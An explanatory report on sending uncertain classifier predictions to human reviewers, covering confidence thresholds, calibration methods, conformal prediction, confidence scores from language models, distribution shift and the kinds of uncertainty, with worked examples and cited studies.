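# Sending uncertain classifier predictions to human reviewers, and the risk of over-reliance on the model

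## How a classifier hands a case to a person

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as labelling a payment fraudulent or legitimate, or assigning an injury report one of many codes. Organisations with more cases than their staff can review often let a classifier decide the cases where its confidence is highest and send the rest to a person. Banks do this with suspicious payments, and video platforms do it with uploads. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a similar approach called "decision referral", in which software decides the mammograms it can assess with high certainty and a radiologist reads the others.

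In this report, a "reviewer" is the person who receives a case from the classifier, such as a moderator, an analyst, an operator or a clinician. A routed case is one the system sends to the reviewer because it rated its own prediction as too uncertain. Machine-learning researchers call the model's part selective prediction, in which the model answers some cases and abstains on the others. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, traces the idea to work C. K. Chow published in 1957.

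### One case from input to record

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics collects more than 200,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries in a yearly survey. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Measure, 2017) gives a typical example. A registered nurse was helping a patient into a wheelchair when the patient slipped, and the nurse suffered a lower back strain trying to catch her. The Bureau needs each description converted to numeric codes. This one gets 29-1141 for the occupation, 1233 for a strain, 322 for the lower back, 7143 for overexertion in catching, and 574 for the patient as the source of the injury. Staff used to read every description and assign the codes themselves.

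The software that Measure describes calculates a probability for every possible code and picks the most probable. That top probability is the confidence score, the number that the classifier, or software built around it, gives for how likely the prediction is to be right. If the score is above a set level, called the threshold, the software enters the code in the file. Otherwise, a member of staff has to supply it. Each code has its own probability, so software can assign some of a report's codes and staff the others. For the 2016 survey, software assigned 68% of the codes for part of the body but only 14% of the codes for the event, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*. The Bureau has since changed models, switching in 2021 to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind current language models, according to Oh (2024)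 in *OSS in the Federal Statistical System*.

Organisations differ in what happens to a case while it waits for a reviewer. TikTok's *Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with California's attorney general, describes software that checks each upload before it appears on the platform. If the software finds no violation, the video goes up. If it finds a possible violation, it removes the video when confidence is high and otherwise passes it to a moderator, who removes it or lets it go up. TikTok also has software that picks out items in the video frames that may break a rule, which gives the moderator a place to start.

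Sending an uncertain case to a reviewer is only one option. *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering* (2026) lists others: requesting more evidence, escalating the case to whoever sets the policy, or rejecting it by default. If an organisation rejects uncertain cases by default, no person reviews them.

The last step is to record the input, the score, the threshold in force, who or what decided, and the answer. Organisations reuse these records. Meta, for instance, trains its moderation software on its reviewers' decisions. The record of a case sent to a reviewer can include a human judgement as well as the model's prediction, while the record of an automatic decision usually includes only the prediction. People discover mistakes in automatic decisions later, if at all, through an appeal, a complaint or a disputed charge.

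Human reviewers can be wrong too. Measure reports that when the Bureau had a group of regional experts code a random sample of 1,000 injury cases, pairs of experts agreed on average only 70.4% of the time. To get answers good enough to grade a classifier against, the Bureau used a process that takes far more work than an ordinary review. Three experts coded each case without seeing the original codes, and the Bureau's national office then settled the disagreements.

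The Bureau's system also differs from pure routing, in which nobody reviews the confident cases. In its handbook chapter on the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses, the Bureau instructs staff to review and validate all automatically assigned codes, including those for confident cases.

### Thresholds, coverage and two kinds of error

In symbols, let f(x) be the classifier's prediction for case x, c(x) its confidence score and τ the threshold. The system returns f(x) when c(x) ≥ τ and abstains otherwise. (Rabanser writes the rule with an uncertainty score, which turns the inequality round.) Coverage is the share of cases the classifier decides without a person, that is, the probability that c(x) ≥ τ. Write A for the accuracy of the automatic decisions and R for the accuracy of the final answers on routed cases. Then

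overall accuracy = coverage × A + (1 − coverage) × R.

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the scores carry real information about errors, raises A. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a detector that sorts academic peer reviews into human-written, AI-generated and AI-polished, decides 79% of reviews automatically at a threshold of 0.80 and is right on 94.7% of them. The trade is less favorable in *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a system for spotting flaws in industrial surfaces, where a threshold of 0.90 sent 237 of 270 test samples to a person and left coverage at 12%. The 237 included both of the classifier's errors, but every prediction with a score between 0.60 and 0.90 was right, so a threshold of 0.60 would have caught the same two errors with far fewer reviews. However, two errors are very little evidence for choosing a threshold.

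Chow's rule, the classical method for choosing the threshold, derives it from the penalties for making an error and for abstaining. The threshold can be changed without retraining the model, so a manager can double or halve the review queue in an afternoon. *When to Trust the Map* (2026), which matches software vulnerabilities in cars to known attack techniques, sorts candidate matches into AUTO, REVIEW and HOLD (wait for more evidence), and shifts work between automation and analysts only by moving the thresholds.

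Many routed decisions are yes-or-no questions, and there the two ways of being wrong have different names and often very different costs. A false positive is a case that the system wrongly treats as positive, such as an honest payment that a bank blocks as fraud. A false negative is a real positive that it misses, such as a fraud that the bank lets through. To control the two separately, designers use two thresholds on the probability p that a case is positive. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, set out the rule:

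- below the lower threshold, the system assigns the negative class automatically
- from the lower threshold up to the upper one, a person decides
- at or above the upper threshold, the system assigns the positive class automatically.

A case with p = 0.02 is a confident negative, and uncertain cases have p near the middle of its range, so p is not a measure of confidence.

If the scores are calibrated, meaning that cases with p = 0.95 are positive 95% of the time, adding up probabilities gives the expected number of errors. Each automatic negative adds p to the expected false negatives, and each automatic positive adds 1 − p to the expected false positives. A hundred payments that the bank clears at p = 0.03 should include about three frauds. Muric and Minton assume that the scores are calibrated and that reviewers never err, so in their model all remaining errors come from automatic decisions.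 Applying the method to their own software for matching database records, they estimate an F1 score (a combined measure of false positives and false negatives, with a maximum of 1) above 0.985 with fewer than 3% of pairs sent to people. As they acknowledge, they had no correct answers to check this against. They calculated it from the scores, so it relies on calibration and perfect reviewers without providing evidence of either.

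### Arrangements that resemble routing

Some ways of working with a classifier look like routing but behave differently. In the most common one, a person sees the model's output on every case and makes every decision, so coverage is zero. A radiologist might read each scan this way, with the model's output on the screen. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) calls this assistance. Routing is what the paper calls delegation, in which each case goes either to the model or to the person, as in its example of content moderation. The paper also describes combination, in which a formula merges the two answers.

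A reviewer who receives a routed case may also see the model's prediction. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, tested such designs in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident, sent the uncertain ones to people, and showed them the AI's prediction. However, showing the prediction added a negligible benefit over selective automation alone.

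Other organisations order the review queue by risk. Meta ranks content by how severe the harm could be, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules. A viral post that almost certainly contains a threat can then go ahead of a borderline joke that nobody has shared, though the joke is the more uncertain case. TikTok may also send videos with very high view counts to moderators. Ranking by risk takes into account how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how likely the model is to be wrong. Large platforms use both risk and uncertainty. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) describes removal where the system is near-certain and prioritised human review where it is less so. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, describes keeping people for high-impact decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts, while AI takes on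 more of the rest.

*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) studies a fraud system that uses two thresholds to approve, review or block payments. Deng adds random audits, in which every payment has the same known chance of being checked, whatever its score. The audits include payments that the model would have handled alone. With routing alone, the organisation would learn only about the cases on which the model was unsure. Deng argues that a score ranks cases but does not by itself justify automating any of them, which requires recent, representative evidence about the automatic decisions.

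Even with audits, the true status of some current payments is always unknown, because fraud labels arrive late. Deng proves that without some assumption about how fast fraud changes, the same data are consistent with today's automatic decisions all being right or all being wrong. Audits also need the same staff who review routed cases, and each audit of an otherwise automatic payment adds one review.

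### A worked example

In this invented example, an organisation has 10,000 cases. Its model decides 9,000 of them and is right on 98%. It sends the other 1,000 to human reviewers. The model's own answers would have been right on 55% of these, while a reviewer working without relying on those answers is right on 75%.

| Stream | Cases | Right, model alone | Right, with independent review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
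| Automatic | 9,000 | 8,820 | 8,820 |
| Routed | 1,000 | 550 | 750 |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,370 | 9,570 |

Review raises the number of correct decisions from 9,370 to 9,570 and cuts the errors from 630 to 430. The gain of 200 is 1,000 × (0.75 − 0.55). The reviewers made 250 of the remaining errors, and the other 180 are in the automatic stream.

### The argument for routing

Those who favour routing argue that a modest amount of human work, aimed at the right cases, makes the whole set of decisions good enough to rely on. The argument has four premises:

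1. Low confidence marks likely errors.
2. Reviewers do better than the model on those cases.
3. Reviewers judge for themselves.
4. The errors left in the automatic stream are few, and someone finds them.

It fails if any one of them fails. In the invented example, if the confidence scores were unrelated to errors, the thousand cases sent to reviewers would be a random sample, containing about 63 of the model's 630 mistakes instead of 450. The reviewers would spend most of their time on cases the model already had right.

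Suppose instead that the scores work but the reviewers are right on only 55% of the routed cases. The total is back at 9,370, so the organisation has paid for a thousand reviews and gained nothing. If the reviewers are right less than 55% of the time, review lowers the total. A more skilled reviewer can beat a mediocre model, but Nalisnick and colleagues point out that beating the best possible model takes information the model does not have.

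A reviewer who could reach 75% alone may also accept the model's answers, which brings the total back to 9,370. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Hiding the model's answer does not guarantee independence either. Evaluations of selective prediction usually assume that, when the model abstains, people decide as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and Banovic (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with clinicians. Withholding predictions restored some of the accuracy that clinicians lost to inaccurate AI, but those who learned that the AI had abstained produced significantly more false negatives, which meant undertreated patients.

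Errors in the automatic stream can lower overall accuracy even when the review queue works as planned. Suppose the organisation believes the model is right on 98% of its 9,000 cases, but the true figure is 95%. The model then makes 450 errors instead of the expected 180, and the total number of correct decisions with review is 9,300, fewer than the organisation thought the model could get right alone. The reviewers would see no difference in their own 1,000 cases, because they would still get 750 right.

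## How a classifier estimates its own certainty

A neural network used as a classifier first calculates a raw number for each class, called an output, and predicts the class with the largest one. To turn the outputs into probabilities, designers usually apply a function called softmax. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each output and divides each result by the total:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

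where z_k is the output for class k. Suppose a network that sorts injury reports into strains, fractures and burns produces the outputs 4, 1 and 0. The exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. The probability of a strain is 54.6 / 58.3, or about 0.94, and this top probability is the confidence score.

Softmax makes the probabilities positive and makes them add up to 1, but the network may still be right on more or fewer than 94% of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.94.

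### Calibration and overconfidence

The usual measure of the mismatch is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To calculate it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the differences, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|.

Suppose a classifier's 100 predictions fall into two bins. The first holds 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.95, of which 90% are correct. The second holds 40 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 75% are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.05. The model is overconfident in the first bin and underconfident in the second, but the two errors do not cancel because ECE uses the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in each bin.

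Neural networks of the early 2000s were typically well calibrated on two-class problems. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that newer networks were not well calibrated. They compared a five-layer network of an older design with a 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The five-layer network's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The 110-layer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy.

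Guo and colleagues explain this overconfidence by how networks are trained. Networks usually learn by minimising the negative log-likelihood, or log-loss, which is −log of the probability given to the right class. A probability of 0.90 gives a loss of 0.105, and a probability of 0.99 gives a loss of 0.010. Once a large network gets nearly every training case right, it can still reduce the loss by pushing its probabilities closer to 1. Those probabilities are too high for new cases, some of which it gets wrong. Late in one training run, the error rate on test data fell from 29% to 27% while the log-loss rose, which means the probabilities got worse even as the predictions improved. Guo and colleagues also found larger calibration errors in deeper and wider networks, though they did not claim to have shown the cause.

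Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found that several recent image models were underconfident on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. One of them, ConvNeXt, was right 86.2% of the time with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older model was right 81.8% of the time with an ECE of only 0.038. The pattern did not hold for medical images, where ConvNeXt and an older network of the same broad family were better calibrated than the alternatives. An organisation therefore has to measure calibration on its own cases, because it cannot infer calibration from a model's age or accuracy.

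### Adjusting the scores after training

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every output by the same number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. With T = 2, the outputs 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0. The exponentials are then 7.39, 1.65 and 1, and the top probability falls from 0.94 to about 0.74. Strain still has the largest output, so the prediction and the model's accuracy do not change. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead of lowering it.

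Engineers choose T by trying values on labelled cases held out of training and taking the one with the lowest log-loss. This lowered the ECE in 18 of the 19 combinations of model and dataset that Guo and colleagues tested. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, the ECE fell from 0.165 to 0.013. The method also works on underconfident models. Hekler and colleagues used it to cut ConvNeXt's ECE from 0.094 to 0.016.

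N'gadi, Laviale and colleagues (2026), in *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, applied temperature scaling to a system that routes cases to experts. Their network sorts images of diatoms, microscopic algae that biologists use to monitor water quality, into 759 classes. The best temperature was 2.12, which cut the ECE from 0.117 to 0.055. With a threshold of 0.934, the software then classified 66.2% of the test images and left the rest to a specialist. The three-class injury report above would narrowly pass that threshold before scaling, at 0.936, but would go to a reviewer after scaling at T = 2.

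Isotonic regression makes fewer assumptions about the shape of the error. It maps the original scores to new ones using the step function that best fits the observed results, provided the new score never falls as the original score rises. Suppose there are four groups of 100 cases, with scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the model is right on 50, 72, 68 and 90 of them. The model is right less often at 0.8 than at 0.7, so the method merges those two groups and gives all 200 cases a new score of 0.70. The other two groups get 0.50 and 0.90.

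Merging creates ties. If staff have time for 200 reviews, they take the 100 cases at 0.50 and then have to pick 100 of the 200 cases at 0.70. They can avoid an arbitrary choice by keeping the original scores and using them to break ties.

Recalibration does not always help. In *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) tested five recalibration methods on 21 classifiers for data in tables, such as loan or patient records. Isotonic regression slightly raised the average log-loss. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, lowered log-loss in only 49.8% of trials. Venn–Abers predictors, which are related to isotonic regression, had the best average result, reducing log-loss by about 14%. For some of the strongest classifiers, recalibration tended to raise log-loss, perhaps partly because the labelled cases set aside for it cannot be used for training.

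The choice of measure affects comparisons between methods for adjusting confidence scores. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2026), in *CalArena*, ran nearly 2,000 experiments and found that methods that adjust scores smoothly beat methods that sort them into bins. They avoid expected calibration error (ECE), which depends on design choices such as how to draw the bins, and prefer measures such as the Brier score. For a confidence score, the Brier score is the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A confidence of 0.9 adds 0.01 if the prediction is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Unlike ECE, the Brier score also depends on how well the scores separate right predictions from wrong ones.

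### Calibration and ranking

A routing system uses confidence scores to pick the least certain cases for review. It may also treat the scores as probabilities to estimate how many errors will remain among the automatic decisions. That estimate requires calibrated scores, but picking cases only requires that wrong predictions tend to have lower scores than right ones.

With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how cases rank by confidence. The top probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two outputs and T is the temperature, so a larger gap gives a higher confidence at any T. If staff can review 1,000 cases, they get the same 1,000 before and after scaling and catch the same errors. Scaling does change the stated probabilities. With a gap of 3, the confidence is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. An organisation that moved from T = 1 to T = 2 and kept its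 threshold at 0.90 would see its review queue grow, but raising the threshold on the original scores would have produced the same queue.

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change the order in which cases rank by confidence. For example, a case with outputs 10, 8 and 0 has a confidence score of 0.88 at T = 1, below the 0.91 of a case with outputs 3, 0 and 0. At T = 2 the scores are 0.73 and 0.69, so the order is reversed. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) argue in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that such swaps bring little benefit. In their tests on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling improved calibration but left the choice of which cases to answer almost as far from ideal as before.

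A score can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for routing. The model in the earlier worked example is right on 93.7% of cases. If the software gave every case a confidence of 0.937, the score would match the accuracy and the ECE would be zero. But every case would be tied, so the review queue would be a random sample and miss most of the errors. A score of 0.98 for the 9,000 easier cases and 0.55 for the 1,000 harder ones also has an ECE of zero, but it sends most of the errors to reviewers. The Brier score differs between the two, at 0.059 for the constant score and 0.042 for the useful one.

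One of the 21 classifiers in Manokhin and Grønhaug's comparison was a baseline that ignored the details of each case and always gave the overall rate of each class. It had the best average rank on one measure of calibration error, but only a few of the weakest models did worse on log-loss.

For routing, researchers need to measure how well a model's confidence ranks right predictions above wrong ones. A common measure is the AUROC, which is the chance here that a randomly chosen right prediction has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.5. Rabanser and Papernot instead compare a model's accuracy at each level of coverage with that of an ideal ranking, which would put every right prediction ahead of every wrong one. In the worked example, the model gets 93.7% of cases right, so with an ideal ranking all the automatic decisions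 at 90% coverage would be correct. The actual automatic decisions are 98% accurate, which leaves a gap of 2 percentage points.

They also suggest training a second model to predict the first one's mistakes, to check whether the ranking could be better. If the second model predicts them better than the confidence scores do, the scores are missing useful information.

### Ensembles and repeated predictions

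Improving the ranking usually requires new information about each case. One way to get it is to train several networks from different random starting points, known together as a deep ensemble, and average their probabilities. Suppose five networks give a payment probabilities of fraud of 0.99, 0.97, 0.95, 0.60 and 0.55. A bank using only the first network would treat the payment as near-certain fraud, but a bank using the ensemble's average of 0.81 might send it to a reviewer. Of the methods Rabanser and Papernot tried on CIFAR-100, an ensemble of five networks narrowed the gap to the ideal ranking the most.

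Training five networks takes about five times the computing of training one. Rabanser developed an alternative that takes less computing. It uses copies of a single network saved at different points in its training, and counts a case as uncertain if the copies disagree about it.

Engineers can also get varied predictions from one trained network. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and repeats the prediction many times. Test-time augmentation changes the input in ways that should not affect the answer, such as flipping or rotating an image. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (Maganti, 2026) compared the two methods on retinal photographs, where the software labels each pixel as blood vessel or background. Six flips and rotations gave an AUROC of 0.881 for telling mislabeled pixels from correctly labeled ones, compared with 0.722 for 30 rounds of dropout, and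 ran about three times as fast. Temperature scaling did not improve the choice of pixels to send to a human reviewer.

More elaborate scores do not always beat the top probability. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) tested many scores on software that identifies molecules from mass spectra, the patterns of fragments that an instrument records. Estimates of the model's lack of knowledge, as opposed to ambiguity in the data, did not improve the choice of which answers to accept. The best overall score combined both kinds of uncertainty, but simple scores based on a single prediction came close with much less computation.

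The choice of which prediction to score mattered more. The software first predicts thousands of small features of the molecule and then searches a database for the best match. Uncertainty about the match was a good guide to whether it was right, but uncertainty about the features was a poor one. An organisation should therefore take its confidence score from the final decision it wants to get right, even if scores for intermediate steps are easier to obtain.

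### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible classes instead of a single class, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It can use the probabilities from almost any classifier, and the guarantee holds even if they are not calibrated.

Suppose a bank wants the set to contain the right class at least 90% of the time. It takes 99 labeled payments that the model did not train on. For each, it calculates 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave the right class, so a high number means the model did badly. The bank uses the 90th smallest of these numbers as a cutoff. (With n cases and an allowed error rate of α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.) For a new payment, the set includes every class for which 1 − p is no higher than the cutoff, where p is now the model's probability for that class.

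If the cutoff is 0.8, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.2. A payment with a 0.10 probability of fraud gets the set {legitimate}, and the bank can clear it automatically. A payment with a 0.35 probability of fraud gets both classes and goes to a reviewer. If the cutoff were 0.3, the set would include only classes with a probability of at least 0.7. A payment with a 0.40 probability of fraud would then get an empty set, which is also a reason to send it to a reviewer.

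The guarantee holds because, if the new payment comes from the same source as the other 99, its value of 1 − p is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the values are ranked from lowest to highest. It therefore has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, in which case the set contains the right class. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases together would not change their probabilities. The assumption fails if, for example, fraudsters have changed their methods since the bank collected the 99 payments.

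Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies to the average over all sets, not to the automatic decisions alone. Suppose 30% of payments get both classes. Those sets always contain the right answer, so all the permitted errors, up to 10% of payments, can fall among the 70% that get a single class. The error rate of the automatic decisions could then be as high as 14%.

Prediction sets can miss the right answer much more often for rare classes than on average. Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, tested the standard method on 15 datasets with a target of 90%. For cases in the rarer class, the set contained the right answer only 30.5% of the time on average. In one dataset of truck faults, only 1.7% of cases are failures of the part in question. A method that never put "failure" in the set would still be right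 on 98.3% of all cases, well above the target. With one family of models, the sets included "failure" for less than 1% of the real failures.

Calculating a separate cutoff for each class fixes this. In the same tests, it raised the average for the rarer class to 92.2%. It also raised the share of cases without exactly one answer from 12.5% to 38.3%, so a reviewer would have about three times as many cases to decide.

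### Language models used as classifiers

Organisations increasingly classify cases by describing the classes to a language model in a prompt and asking for a label. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) groups 27 ways of getting a confidence score from such a model by whether they use token probabilities, the model's self-reports or agreement between repeated answers.

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, using softmax to calculate a probability for each possible next token. If the model must answer "fraud" or "legitimate", software can use the probability of the chosen label as the confidence score. Many commercial services do not provide these probabilities, but users can instead ask the model to write a confidence from 0 to 100 next to its label. They can also run the same prompt several times with some randomness and count how often each label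 comes up, so that three matching labels out of four give a confidence of 0.75.

Semantic entropy extends agreement to free-text answers. Software groups the answers by meaning, so that "back strain" and "pulled muscle in the back" count as the same answer, and calculates −Σ p log p, where p is the share of answers in each group. If all ten answers mean the same thing, the result is 0. If eight mean one thing and two mean another, it is 0.50, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. When the model can only choose from a fixed list of labels, the wording doesn't vary, so the method adds nothing to a count of labels.

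*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) compares the main methods on four classification tasks, including sorting film reviews by sentiment and questions by topic. The table gives each method's averages for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. Cost is relative to asking the model for the label alone.

| Source of the confidence score | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
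| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probability of the label token | 0.623 | 0.283 | 1.0× |
| Self-reported confidence | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7× |
| Self-reported confidence for two guesses | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3× |
| Agreement among four answers | 0.573 | 0.296 | 4.0× |
| Average self-reported confidence over four answers | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8× |
| Random numbers | 0.482 | 0.223 | 1.0× |

None of the methods ranked cases well. The best one gave a right answer a higher score than a wrong one about 69% of the time, and agreement among four answers was not far above chance. The random numbers had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than all but one method, which is another reason not to choose a routing score by its ECE.

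Self-reported confidence also takes few distinct values. On one set of film reviews, the model gave only eight different numbers, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. A manager can set a threshold only between those values. One threshold gave 97.9% accuracy with 23.6% of the reviews left undecided, and the next gave 98.7% accuracy with 39.7% undecided. Merdjanovska and colleagues produced finer scores by using the probabilities the model assigned to the possible digits. If the model writes "95" but also gives some probability to "8" as the first digit, the score is a little lower than 95. With these scores, the model could reach 98% accuracy while leaving 28.1% of the reviews undecided.

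Other comparisons differ on which method is best. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested two models on the same 100 trivia questions. Self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.956 for one model and 0.937 for the other, compared with 0.765 and 0.790 for agreement with three further answers to the same question. Agreement fails when a model makes the same mistake every time, which happened in six of the two models' 17 combined errors. With so few errors, the exact figures are uncertain, but they show that repeating a question does not expose every mistake.

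A model's self-reported confidence can be too high and can change with the wording of the prompt. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models asked only to state a percentage report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (2025) found that models that handle both images and text were consistently overconfident, though those trained to reason at length were slightly better calibrated. When Meyer and colleagues asked for the confidence again with an equivalent prompt, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

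Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure token probabilities. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) kept each answer and its self-reported confidence fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when its probability was read. Across 20 combinations of five open models and four question sets, token probabilities had an average AUROC of 0.568 when read after the bare question and 0.757 when read after the prompt that had produced the answer, compared with 0.702 for self-reports. In 8 of the 20 combinations, the change clearly reversed which method ranked answers better.

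An organisation that can see token probabilities should therefore take them from the same prompt it uses for its decisions. It should also compare the methods on its own labelled cases, because results differed widely between studies. The best AUROC was 0.689 on Merdjanovska and colleagues' classification tasks and 0.956 on Meyer and colleagues' trivia. Most of the models in these studies are smaller or older than the strongest models of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those newer models.

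### Data unlike the training data

All these scores depend on the cases used to train the model. Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the classes in those cases, so it cannot indicate that none of them fits. Suppose the network that sorts injuries into strains, fractures and burns receives a report of heatstroke. If words about heat push the output for burns to 4 and leave the others at 0, the network predicts a burn with a confidence of 0.96. At a threshold of 0.90, the case never reaches a reviewer, and the organisation would find the error only by checking its automatic decisions.

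The change can be subtler than a missing class. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage, and on tissue images for cancer detection from a hospital that supplied no training data. As the damage to the photographs increased, the models' accuracy at each level of coverage fell further below what an ideal ranking of the cases would achieve. The models made some errors with high confidence, so abstaining on uncertain cases no longer left a reliable set of automatic decisions.

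A classifier calibrated on familiar data can still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar data. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose for every model as the data moved away from the training data. Without scaling, some underconfident models had seemed to improve, because unfamiliar data tends to push models toward overconfidence, which offset part of their original underconfidence.

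Hekler and colleagues found the same effect in newer image models, so recalibration can backfire. Temperature scaling removes the models' underconfidence on familiar images, which would have helped keep them calibrated on unfamiliar ones. Scaling increased the expected calibration error (ECE) of one model, EVA, by 0.018 on badly damaged images and by 0.034 on the worst ones. On images of skin lesions, even the newer models became less well calibrated as the images got worse, whether or not they were underconfident on familiar images.

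Language models show a similar drop. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) took the most common of several answers and averaged the confidence the model stated for it. The ECE was 0.176 on the kinds of questions used for its calibration training and 0.305 on other kinds. Extra training to improve calibration reduced these to 0.097 and 0.182, but the ECE was still higher on the unfamiliar questions.

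A model's uncertainty estimates sometimes still rank its predictions well when its accuracy falls. Maganti applied the retina software, without retraining, to two collections of images from other sources. Its vessel-tracing score fell by 6.5 points, but the AUROC for finding wrong pixels stayed above 0.83. A reviewer with a fixed number of hours would still have received many of the wrong pixels to check. But more errors would have remained among the pixels accepted without review, and nobody could have told how many more from a threshold chosen on the original images.

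An organisation fits temperatures, isotonic steps and conformal cutoffs to past cases with known answers, so it has to refit them when its cases change. Refitting requires recent cases with known answers, but in fields such as fraud detection the answers arrive late.

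## Ambiguous cases, unfamiliar cases and missing context

A confidence score of 0.55 shows that a model is unsure, but not why. The evidence may support more than one answer. If an injury report clearly describes a worker who slipped while catching a falling box and hurt her back, a reviewer could still classify the event as a slip or as overexertion. The case may instead be unlike the training data, which had no examples of heatstroke in the case described earlier. Or the input may lack the deciding fact. If a report mentions only a fall and a painful wrist, it takes a scan to show whether the wrist is broken, and the classifier never receives one.

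A reviewer could classify the wrist report after calling the clinic, but rereading it would not help. The report about the falling box already contains all the facts, so the reviewer doesn't need to call anyone.

None of these problems guarantees a low score. The network was confident that the heatstroke was a burn.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance or noise in the thing the model predicts, and epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned. Uncertainty is usually considered epistemic if more data would remove it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) surveys methods that try to separate the two.

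The standard measure compares the predictions of several plausible models:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of each prediction + disagreement between the models.

Entropy has the same formula as in semantic entropy, but with base-2 logarithms, so a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The average entropy on the right is the aleatoric part, and the disagreement is the epistemic part. If two networks each give a payment a 0.5 probability of fraud, the total is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one network gives a probability of 1 and the other gives 0, the average probability and the total entropy are the same as before, but each network is certain, so all of the entropy is epistemic. A confidence score based on the average probability would be 0.5 in both cases, so the two payments would have the same place in the review queue.

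Researchers disagree about how to describe even this simple example. *Position* (2025) uses a similar one to show that definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict. When two models are certain of opposite predictions, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between plausible models, but almost zero if it depends on how many models remain plausible, because only two are left.

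The boundary also depends on the choice of input. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the variance of the answer among cases with the same input, or Var(Y | x). By this definition, uncertainty about the roll of a fair die is purely aleatoric, but it would fall to zero if the input included every relevant physical quantity. Similarly, if a classifier reads only the wrist report, its uncertainty about whether this wrist is broken counts as aleatoric because training on a million more reports would not remove it, but adding the scan would. An organisation that treats aleatoric uncertainty as impossible to reduce could therefore give up on cases that a phone call would resolve.

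Unfamiliar cases cause a different problem for the two categories. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an example in which all the training cases come from one group, where the labels are coin flips. The new case comes from another group, where a single hidden fact fixes every label. Developers learn nothing about that fact by collecting more cases from the first group, but one labelled case from the second would reveal it. The standard measure counts all the uncertainty about the new case as epistemic, even though more training data of the same kind never reduces it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both this measure and the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty as the reducible kind. The paper proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that requires data from somewhere else.

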